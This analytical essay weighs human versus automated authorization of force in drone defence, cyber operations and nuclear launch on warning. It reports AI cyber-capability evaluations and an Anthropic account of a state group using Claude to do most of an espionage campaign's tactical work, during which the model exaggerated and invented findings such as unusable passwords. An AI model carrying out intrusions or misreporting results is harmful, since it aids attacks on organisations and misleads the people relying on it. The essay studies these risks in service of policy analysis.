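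Houthi attacks had at times left sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024). But investigators called the USS Gettysburg's firing on friendly F/A-18s entirely avoidable, and the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, according to Janes. Technical faults also made the jets harder to recognise, because the data link that ships use to share positions kept dropping out (Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*). The investigation largely faulted sailors who had too little training and relied too much on technology, Fine Day Radio reports. Having humans decide whether to fire didn't protect the jets, because those humans shared the same confused picture.

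The same may be true of the three American jets shot down over Kuwait. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites unconfirmed reports that the Kuwaiti pilot suspected of firing at them may have been responding to Iranian drones.

Hostile objects make up a much larger share of the traffic in a drone raid than in the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot crews saw very few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Suppose friendly aircraft make 3,000 flights in a week when 1,422 hostile drones attack, and software mistakes one flight in 1,000 for a drone. It would raise three false alarms among more than 1,400 real ones. Because 99.8% of the alarms are correct, an operator who has approved hundreds of them has little reason to doubt the next, so three friendly aircraft could be shot down despite the software's accuracy.

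Shared identification systems can reduce the danger of friendly fire. Ukraine's Patriot batteries arrived in 2023 without the data link they would need to recognise F-16 fighters, and at first neither the jets nor the ground units used common identification signals. Ukraine signed an agreement in June 2025 to connect the jets and ground units. Sweijs and colleagues count four F-16 losses from more than 38 delivered, none confirmed as friendly fire.

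### Group approval, closed airspace and limits on size and speed

Group approval is safer if it covers a list of specific radar tracks that an officer has looked at, so that anything appearing later needs a new decision. If the officer instead approves fire at everything in an area for half an hour, that approval also covers a friendly jet returning during that time. A list would have made someone consider each of Gettysburg's targets separately, though it would not have saved them if the crew had added them by mistake.

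A true swarm would make such lists harder to maintain. Its drones could split up, and a second group could wait behind the first until the defenders had fired. The officer might have to approve new tracks every few seconds, in which case advance authorization for a small area would work better.

A commander can make that area safer by closing it to crewed aircraft. Over a tank company, a zone 2 km across and a few hundred metres high would probably be enough. Friendly drones would cross it at agreed points, as they do in Casey's story. A country can't do this so easily over its cities and airports. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civil flights since the 2022 invasion, but Gulf states depend on civil flights.

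Where the airspace has to stay open, people may prefer to approve each shot. In August 2026, Romanian authorities detected a drone near the Moldovan border at 4:44 a.m. A Spanish F-18 found it on radar, and the pilot received approval and shot it down at 5:01, according to National Herald's *Ukraine launches one of largest drone attacks on Russia*. A Shahed can fly about 52 km in 17 minutes. The ministry did not say how long approval took, but this method suits a single drone in peacetime far better than a raid.

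Limits on size and speed can protect aircraft within the area. A Shahed-136 has a wingspan of 2.5 m, about a quarter of a typical light aircraft's. Speed alone is a poor test because light aircraft and helicopters can fly just as slowly. It is even less useful against jet-powered drones, which fly at 300 to 600 km/h and overlap in speed with airliners near an airport. These made up nearly 60% of Russia's drones in the November week. A rule that combines small size with a closed area is therefore more reliable than one that depends on speed. Radar doesn't measure wingspan directly, so a crew may need a camera to confirm it.

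None of these methods works quickly if nobody knows who may authorize fire. The Cipher Brief describes a March 2025 war game in which more than 100 people from 30 agencies practised responding to drone attacks on US military sites. A major concern to emerge was the lack of clear rules of engagement across nearly 500 installations. Officials could write those rules before any drone appears.

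## Defending networks and preparing cyber attacks

States and criminals break into computer networks to steal information, extort money or sabotage equipment. A defender may have only minutes to stop an intruder who has just got in. An attacker who wants to damage something important usually prepares for months or years, which leaves time for several people to approve the operation.

### From one laptop to the whole network

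Suppose criminals want to lock a manufacturer's files and demand a ransom.

1. Entry: an employee opens a malicious attachment, which gives the intruders control of one laptop.
2. Foothold: they install software that lets them return, and look for passwords.
3. Breakout: they use a stolen password to get into a second computer.
4. Spread: they work towards the servers that hold the company's user accounts and backups.
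5. Harm: they copy the files, encrypt the originals and ask for money.

Breakout time is the interval between intruders' entry into a network and their first move from the machine they entered through to another. During that interval, defenders can end the intrusion by disconnecting one machine, but afterwards they have to find every machine the intruders have reached.

CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. It said intruders moved 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one case intruders began copying data within four minutes of getting in.

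Suppose security software needs two minutes to raise an alarm and one minute to cut off the laptop. A 29-minute breakout leaves an analyst 26 minutes to check other records and call a colleague. But if ten alarms are already waiting and each takes five minutes, the analyst won't reach the new one for 50 minutes. A 27-second breakout is over before the alarm sounds, so even an automatic response would come too late unless the software noticed the intruder within seconds.

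CrowdStrike sells protection against fast intruders, so it gains when customers worry about speed. Its average also leaves out state spies, who often prefer to stay hidden. Figures from anyone without a commercial interest are hard to find, but Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, at least draws on a separate set of cases, from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the extortion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The drop is therefore largely a result of better organisation among criminals, and the second group may still wait before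 doing any harm.

Mandiant also measures dwell time, the time intruders are inside a network before anyone notices. The median rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days. In 48% of the investigations, the victims did not find the first evidence themselves. An analyst's five-minute check makes little difference to an intrusion that nobody notices for two weeks. An automatic response wouldn't help either, because it can act only on what the software detects.

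### Automatic responses and what they can break

Defenders can automate some responses fairly safely because they can undo them. Isolating a computer blocks all its connections except the one to the security team's console, from which an analyst can release it. Suspending an account stops its owner from logging in until an administrator restores it. Wiping a disk is riskier to automate because a mistake could destroy the only copy of something.

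Reversing an automated response doesn't always reverse its effects. Taking a computer offline for an hour may only delay an office worker, but it could keep a surgeon from seeing a scan they need. If software suspends an account that the payroll program uses, hundreds of people may not get paid on time. Intruders can also provoke these responses, for example by making administrators' accounts look compromised so that the software locks the administrators out.

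Isolating computers automatically can disrupt work when an alarm is false. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and its software wrongly isolates one in 2,000 each day, or five in total. If a technician clears each within an hour, the company loses at most five hours of work, which is little compared with the damage from a ransom attack. But the loss could be much larger if one of the five is the server that runs the production line.

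The company can deal with this by authorizing some responses in advance. Its managers might let the software isolate any office laptop for up to an hour, and no more than 30 at once, but never touch the machines on a protected list. The head of IT, the factory manager and the payroll manager can agree on that list before an attack, since each knows which machines their department can't do without.

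An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief goes further, arguing that a defence can run only at human speed while a person makes the decision, and that in some settings human review is "the step that ensures we lose". Its main evidence concerns vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, which shows the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use falling to a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. AI tools can now write patches for such flaws, but the patches still wait for a person to review them.

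Faster approval would help only where a patch exists. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. When there is a patch, a company can let software install it on office machines immediately, but wait for an engineer to test it before patching the computer that runs a turbine. The essay recommends treating reversible actions with contained effects differently from other actions, and patching an isolated system differently from choosing targets for lethal strikes.

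### The warnings before the 2015 blackout

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. At about 3:30 p.m., operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the switches that connect substations to the grid. The hackers attacked a second company at roughly the same time and a third about half an hour later. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, concludes that the victims had little time to respond once the hackers began opening switches.

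The companies had plenty of time before that. The hackers had probably got in through deceptive emails as early as May 2014, 575 days before the blackout. The laboratory's analysts listed 48 signs that the hackers' preparations would have left, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 34 of them. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 study of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, reports that all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted on it.

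Automatic isolation might not have saved them at 3:30, because the hackers were using valid accounts and ordinary commands, which software could easily mistake for an operator's work. Limiting how many switches one person can open without a colleague's confirmation might have helped more. The limit would need an exception for emergencies, when engineers have to disconnect parts of the grid quickly.

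The case also shows that disconnecting a system can have drawbacks. The operators could see less of the grid after they took their control systems offline, and the hackers had also disrupted telephones. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand in six hours. Because the hackers had ruined the equipment that relayed remote commands, staff were still running the substations manually more than two months later.

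### Nineteen months to cause six hours without power

The same attack shows how long sabotage takes to prepare. The dates for the first three steps come from Maschmeyer's reconstruction.

1. Access: on May 12, 2014, the hackers emailed employees of the energy companies, and somebody opened the attachment.
2. Reconnaissance: they needed about five months to get from the office network to the systems that control the grid.
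3. Tools and skills: they spent another 14 months learning to operate the equipment.
4. Testing: attackers try their methods on a copy of the target or on a less important victim. Without this step they may discover a mistake only during the attack.
5. Approval: somebody decides whether to go ahead, against which targets and when.

A two-week review by lawyers, commanders and ministers would have taken up about 2% of the 575 days, and could have happened while the hackers were still learning. Such figures depend on where the count starts. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* summarises an industry investigation that put the start of reconnaissance about six months before the blackout. The hackers may also have spent part of the time waiting for an order or a suitable date, so elapsed time can overstate the work involved.

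Other operations took even longer. Forensic evidence suggests that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, took five years to develop. Maschmeyer compared five Russian operations against Ukraine, four of which investigators attribute to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours; staff restored them from backups before the vote |
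| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Six-hour blackout |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout of 75 minutes; an error in network addresses spoiled part of the attack |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a scale that measurably reduced Ukraine's GDP, and also hit unintended victims |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Small disruption that stayed under control |

Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a three-way trade-off between speed, control and intensity, which is how severe the effects are and how many systems they reach. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes and are easier to discover. Attacking more systems, or more sensitive ones, also raises the risk of discovery. Control requires further study and testing, which takes time. Improving any one of the three therefore tends to worsen the other two, and an operation cannot maximise more than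 two at once.

NotPetya fits Maschmeyer's theory well. Its creators adapted existing malware and let it spread by itself, gaining speed and scale but losing control over where it went. The 2016 attack on the grid fits less obviously, because more preparation produced a shorter blackout. Maschmeyer's explanation is that the hackers were attempting something more destructive. That may be right, but if greater ambition can explain any failure, his five cases are a weak test of the theory.

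Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors in judging cyber operations to be of limited use. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, leaders would most want a fast cyber attack in the situations where it is least likely to work.

### A hostage and a 30-minute deadline

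Neslony (2026), a former commander of US cyber units, instead thinks US Cyber Command is slow because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. Only a few dozen of its people can build and adapt tools during an operation, and distant senior officials have to approve every significant step. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, he recalls that special forces once needed his team to find an American hostage within 30 minutes because a group linked to al-Qaeda was about to move her. He wants 30 minutes or less to become the standard.

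In Neslony's examples, hackers mostly help other forces, for instance by locating somebody, rather than attack something like a power grid. He accepts that high-end attacks on well-protected targets, such as Iranian centrifuges, take months or years. He values constant access to adversaries' networks but warns that it is fragile and often unusable in a crisis. He would therefore start with whatever is available at the time and combine it with the work of special forces, intelligence agencies or police. He also wants the best operators to turn their techniques into tools that others can use, so some of the work would still come before the 30 minutes began.

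He would fix slow approval with advance authorization. He compares it to the specialist on the ground who may call in air strikes under rules that commanders have already set, and he would send only some cases to higher headquarters. Advance authorization suits a short deadline, but 30 minutes is also long enough to phone someone. If an officer can explain the case and get an answer in ten minutes, two people can approve one after the other and leave ten minutes for the operation, or both can join one call and leave 20.

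According to a Lawfare summary of Maschmeyer's research, victims who discover an intrusion can cancel stolen passwords, fix the flaw and remove the malware. An attacker who expects this may have to strike quickly or lose months of work. Officials planning an attack can prepare by deciding, while their access to the network is still secure, whether they would rush to use it or give it up.

### How much preparation AI saves

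AI could shorten reconnaissance and tool building, because much of that work consists of reading, searching and writing code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

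A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also completed a second simulation, centred on industrial control systems, in three of ten. AISI estimates the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then outperformed both trends.

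These results are less relevant to secret sabotage than to break-ins at poorly protected companies. The simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access. It was also not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas real saboteurs must stay hidden while they learn how their target works. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and planned tests with active defences.

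*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People still chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

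Even on the least favourable combination of those figures, human approval took about a seventh of the total time. The group didn't have to keep people involved, so it presumably found them useful. One likely reason is that the AI exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though later models may make fewer of these errors. This account comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models.

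Experts disagree about how much AI has already sped up ordinary intrusions. CrowdStrike credits AI with accelerating attacks and counted 89% more operations by groups that use it. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most of them to human and organisational failures. Both could be right, because AI may help intruders exploit those failures faster.

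Officials would still have time to review an attack plan if preparation became much faster. If AI had cut the 19 months before the Ukrainian blackout to a week, a one-day review would have taken a seventh of that time. Officials could also have done the review while the software was still running.

### Automatic counterattack

An automatic counterattack system would detect an intrusion and, without human approval, break into or disable the computers it came from. This goes beyond defence because it affects machines that belong to someone else. The case for machine speed is most open to dispute here.

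The argument for disabling an attacker's server at machine speed is strongest when that server is directing attacks on thousands of victims. Disabling it could protect all of them, including those with poor defences, whereas blocking the connection at one's own network protects only that network. More victims might lose their data with every minute of delay. But disabling the server works only against malware that needs continuing instructions. Malware that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, may keep spreading after the server is disabled.

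The main difficulty is attribution, or working out who is responsible. Sandworm sent its emails to the Ukrainian energy companies through a server it had taken over at a Portuguese university. An automatic counterattack on the sender would have hit a university in a NATO country and left the hackers unharmed. Other emails to Ukrainian targets had forged addresses that made them appear to come from Ukraine's energy ministry and parliament. Software can identify a machine within seconds, but people may need days or months to find out who controlled it. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the 2025 campaign, even though the hackers were using its own service.

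Waiting to identify the attacker usually does the defender little harm, because cutting the connection stops the immediate damage whoever is responsible. To strike back, the defender also needs a way into the attacker's systems. Finding one takes time, so a fast counterattack has to rely on either crude methods or access that the defender's hackers gained earlier. If they gained access earlier, officials had the whole preparation period to decide when to use it.

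If two countries both used automatic counterattack, a third party could also trick them into fighting each other by routing an attack on one through the other's computers. People would need time to question the computers' reports, as they do with false alarms in nuclear warning systems, and automatic counterattack would leave them none.

Private companies should not make this decision, and US law generally forbids them to break into other people's computers, even in response to an attack. A government that wanted the option of doing so would need an intelligence official to vouch for the attribution, a commander to accept the military consequences, and someone from the foreign ministry if the server is in another country. These officials could approve a list of particular servers in advance, with an expiry date and a limit on the effects. The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would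 not provide this check, because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities.

### Which cyber decisions need machine speed

The table applies the criterion's two conditions (too little time for people, and no better solution through advance authorization) to the decisions described above.

| Decision | Time usually available | Can people decide earlier? | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|---|
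| Isolating an office computer or suspending an ordinary account | Seconds to half an hour | Yes, with limits on type, number and duration | Advance authorization; software acts and a person reviews afterwards |
| Disconnecting a hospital server or a power company's control system | Sometimes only minutes | Only if staff can work without it | The person on duty, unless they have practised a fallback |
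| Using access already gained to help a military mission | About 30 minutes, often more | Yes, for named systems and effects | Two people, or advance authorization |
| Preparing and launching a major attack | Months or years | Yes | Full review by several officials |
| Counterattacking outside one's own network | Mostly as long as the defender chooses | Only for systems already attributed | Several officials, before or after the attack |

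Isolating an office computer meets the first condition in the fastest cases but not the second. Disconnecting a control system comes closest to meeting both, because the time can be very short and a mistaken shutdown may do as much damage as the intruder. Practising a fallback makes disconnection easier to approve beforehand. After the 2015 blackout, Ukraine's national grid operator learned to switch quickly to manual control, and when hackers cut power to part of Kyiv a year later, its staff restored it in 75 minutes. A company that can do the same can tolerate software occasionally disconnecting its control system by mistake.

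## Nuclear retaliation on warning of an attack

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. US documents usually call it launch under attack, though some writers reserve that term for a launch after stronger confirmation. The president may use this option but doesn't have to. The decision must be made in minutes, whereas a government planning a cyber attack usually has months to review it.

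Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, a study by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this sole authority to a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

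### Thirty minutes from Russia

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline of what would probably happen after a Russian launch. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer and a founder of Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. His timeline involves NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces.

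| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
| 4 | Warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
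| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–17.5 | The president announces a decision and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command centre sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
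| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The president has to decide by about minute 17 because the remaining steps take up to ten minutes. Sending the order takes up to three minutes, the crews need two, and the missiles need five to leave their silos.

The briefing lasts about a minute. The secretary of defense and other advisers join the call if they can connect in time, but Blair says they sometimes fail to do so in exercises and real events. Those who connect only listen unless the president asks for their views, so a president could decide after hearing from one general.

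Planners do much of the work before a warning arrives. A military aide carries a book of prepared strikes for the president to choose from, and lawyers have already checked those strikes against the law of war. According to Knight-Boyle, staff could draw up a new strike with a few weapons during a crisis, but not one with hundreds. Planners cannot determine in advance whether a particular warning will be real.

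### Why the estimates differ

The Congressional Research Service, citing outside analysts, reports that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Lewis gives "at best 2-3 minutes" in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an explainer for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and four minutes in the title of a 2016 article.

These estimates all assume a flight of about half an hour. They differ mainly in their starting point for counting time. Blair's timeline shows this difference if the president must decide by minute 17.

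| Clock starts when | Minute | Time left for the president |
|---|---|---|
| Staff first notify the president, at the earliest | 4 | 13 minutes |
| The briefing begins | 9 | 8 minutes |
| The briefing ends | 10 | 7 minutes |
| Radars confirm the attack, at the latest | 15 | 2 minutes |

The Congressional Research Service counts the time to absorb the information, review the options and decide, which roughly matches the eight minutes from the start of the briefing. Lewis first subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is really under way, which leaves two or three minutes. Blair's timeline leaves about the same after a late radar confirmation, and confirmation at minute 13 would leave four minutes.

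Estimates can also differ in how much time they allow for the launch itself. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, leaving 25 minutes for everything before it. Blair allows ten minutes between the president's decision and the last missile leaving its silo.

Lewis's figure is the best guide to how much time a president would have to decide with both satellite and radar evidence. A consultation probably takes 2 to 10 minutes, so the president might have time to ask one adviser who is already on the call. These figures are all outsiders' reconstructions of a procedure that nobody has used in a real attack.

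### Missiles from a submarine near the coast

Missiles fired from a submarine close to the United States might arrive in half the time, about 15 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that missiles from submarines off the East Coast could destroy the White House within six or eight minutes, and wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time. The effect on the president depends on the target. If the flight takes 15 minutes and the rest of Blair's timeline stays the same:

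- To launch missiles from silos that the submarine is attacking, the president would have to decide by minute 5. The warning crews would have given their first assessment only a minute earlier, and nobody would have briefed him.
- If the submarine attacks Washington, the order has to leave before minute 15. Sending it takes up to three minutes, so the president would have to decide by minute 12, two minutes after the briefing.

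Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight. A country cannot launch on warning of an attack it does not detect, so deterring such an attack depends on weapons and commanders that would survive it.

### Silos, submarines and the people who give orders

The United States keeps about 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, and Russia knows where they are. Falcone and colleagues write that the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy the silos and command centres in a surprise attack. Submarines at sea are much harder to find. Even in Blair's timeline, the submarines start firing only after the first Russian warheads have landed.

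The silos may also be less vulnerable than planners feared. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of ICBMs survive a first strike. They add that the United States would have fewer military targets to hit, because many Russian silos would be empty. Such simulations depend on assumptions about how accurate and reliable Russian warheads are.

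The command system is a greater weakness. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, warns in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that even a small nuclear strike could threaten it. He writes that getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult if the attack killed the president before the president acted. The military keeps aircraft that can take over from the main command centres, and some of these aircraft can relay orders to submarines or launch ICBMs remotely.

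A government cannot control the flight time of incoming missiles, but the need to decide by minute 17 comes mostly from its own choice to keep missiles in fixed silos and try to fire them before they are hit. A president who relies on submarines can wait. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. The danger to the president is harder to avoid, but governments can reduce it by moving the president quickly and keeping a successor elsewhere.

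The deadline also matters less in a crisis than in a surprise attack. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that on an ordinary day only some submarines are at sea and no bombers are on alert, so the president would lose many options if the ICBMs were destroyed. In a crisis, the United States could send out more submarines and put bombers on alert, but an enemy might take that as preparation for an attack.

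Advance authorization can replace a hurried decision about firing a ship's guns, and the United States once tried it for nuclear weapons. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance included a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson changed the orders after all the advisers at a 1968 meeting recommended major revisions. Later administrations withdrew the remaining advance authority because "the risks outweighed the benefits", according to Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command.

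In July 2026, President Trump claimed he had left standing orders to destroy Iran if it assassinated him. Dagens' *Trump takes another page from the dictator's playbook* quotes Garrett Graff, who studies secret government survival plans, as saying that the United States has never used a "dead man's switch" and that the decision would pass to the vice president.

Retaliation therefore doesn't meet the criterion for machine speed. The slack is very short only if the president wants to save the silo missiles, and waiting would lose some weapons but not the ability to retaliate.

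### Four false alarms

Warning crews on both sides have reported attacks that were not happening. Four cases are the best known.

| Date | What the system showed | Cause | How people caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A large Soviet attack, on US screens | Test data had got into the live warning system | Officers checked directly with satellite and radar stations, which saw nothing |
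| June 3, 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip in US communications equipment | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed no attack |
| September 26, 1983 | Five US missiles, on Soviet screens | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would be far larger; ground radars saw nothing |
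| January 25, 1995 | A rocket near Norway that resembled a submarine missile, on Russian radar | Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights | Crews tracked it until it was clearly heading away from Russia |

In 1979 US fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. Norway had told Russia about the 1995 launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorize a nuclear strike. Analysts disagree about how close that alarm came to causing a war.

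In three of the cases, other sensors contradicted the alarm. US procedure uses the same check by comparing data from satellites, which detect heat, with data from radars, which detect reflected radio waves, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. A president who decides before the radar data arrives gives up that check. In 1995 the Russians needed extra time to see where the rocket was going.

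A false alarm is much more likely than a surprise attack. If, for example, a serious false alarm happened once in ten years and a real surprise attack once in a thousand, about 99 in 100 sudden alarms would be false. The odds change in a crisis because an attack is more likely. Officers are also readier to believe that one is happening.

Correcting an error can take longer than a missile's flight. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false missile warning by pressing the wrong button, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message. The military had detected no missile, and its warning system was not involved.

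New software could make false alarms harder to catch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is replacing much of its nuclear command system, which some estimates put at 250 separate systems. Dumbacher expects most upgrades to replace analogue equipment with digital, and thinks AI is more likely to be used in planning, intelligence and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the military is also adding AI to systems meant to predict launches.

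Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning officer in 2028 whose new tools no longer let him see the raw sensor data. Officers recognized the 1979 and 1980 alarms as false by checking sensors directly. Falcone and colleagues also note that real launches are too rare to provide much training data, and that years of correct "no attack" reports can encourage automation bias. If one program interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, agreement between them would be weaker evidence, because a single software error could affect both.

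### Keeping the option or delaying the strike

Supporters argue that launch under attack helps to deter a first strike, because an enemy gains little by aiming at silos it expects to be empty when its warheads arrive. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also argue that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack when relations are fairly calm.

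Critics reply that having the option to launch on warning pressures a president to use it. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina want to take ICBMs off alert and give up that option. They argue that retaliation need not be immediate to deter an attack. Launch crews cannot recall a missile, so a president who believed a false warning and fired ICBMs would start a nuclear war.

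Weaver has two objections to taking ICBMs off alert. The guidance system of the Minuteman, the current US ICBM, was designed to run continuously and often fails to restart after maintenance. And if both countries took their missiles off alert, they might race to put them back on alert in a crisis, and whoever finished first would have an incentive to strike. Engineers could give a future missile a guidance system that restarts reliably, so the danger of a race is the stronger objection.

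Winnefeld's alternative, which he calls "decide under attack", leaves the missiles on alert. It would work as follows:

1. Sensors report an attack, and the president is unsure whether it is real.
2. The president orders a response by submarines, bombers already in the air and any ICBMs that survive, but delays it by a few hours.
3. If no warheads land, the president cancels the order.
4. If the attack is real, the forces carry out the order even if the president is dead, unless he has survived and changed it.

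A president who was certain that an attack was real could still order an immediate launch. Winnefeld wants to prevent both a failure to answer a real attack because of doubt and retaliation after a false warning. The delayed order reduces both risks because a president who doubts the warning no longer has to choose between launching at once and doing nothing.

Once the president gives the order, it works like a weapon with a human on the loop, because it will be carried out unless he cancels it. Winnefeld accepts that the order could go wrong if the warning was false and the president died or lost contact with his forces before cancelling it. He thinks this is extremely unlikely. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy or terrorist group could try to cause such a failure by faking a warning and then cutting communications, but they argue that the delay and the backup communications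 would make the plot hard to carry out.

Others object that bombers already provide a delayed option because their pilots can turn back. Winnefeld answers that bombers carry only a small part of the US force and are rarely on alert. Dumbacher doubts that the military will adopt the proposal because it might weaken deterrence and allies' confidence in US protection. The effect on deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. An enemy has little reason to attack if it expects the order to survive the president's death, but it might take the risk if it expects the president to cancel the order.

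Peter Feaver, a political scientist, would gain time differently, by building missile defences good enough to stop the incoming warheads while the president consults. Knight-Boyle replies that Russia and China could build more missiles to overwhelm the defences, and that both countries cite US missile defence as a reason for developing new weapons such as hypersonic gliders.

### Russia, China and the 2024 statement

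Under its published doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information about a ballistic missile attack on its territory. A revision in November 2024 added a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. Ukraine has since sent more than a thousand drones into Russia in one night without a nuclear response, so the doctrine evidently doesn't require Russia to use nuclear weapons whenever one of these conditions is met.

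Russia also reportedly has a system called Dead Hand, meant to ensure retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. Winnefeld calls it automated, but in other accounts, officers in a bunker take the final step. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to Russia's nuclear codes, though it is unclear whether all three must take part in a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Use Authority* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, was due to expire on February 5, 2026. Without a limit, either country can add warheads that threaten the other's silos.

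For decades China kept a small nuclear force and planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating. The Pentagon says China is now moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would detect incoming missiles and fire before they land. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of this change than its growing number of warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts that number at about 600.

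China has the same reason as the United States to launch quickly, because it also keeps missiles in silos. A draft Pentagon report estimates that China has probably put more than 100 solid-fuel missiles in silos, according to Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*, a Bosnian summary of a Reuters report. China says it will not use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is compatible with that promise, but a false alarm could lead China to break it by mistake.

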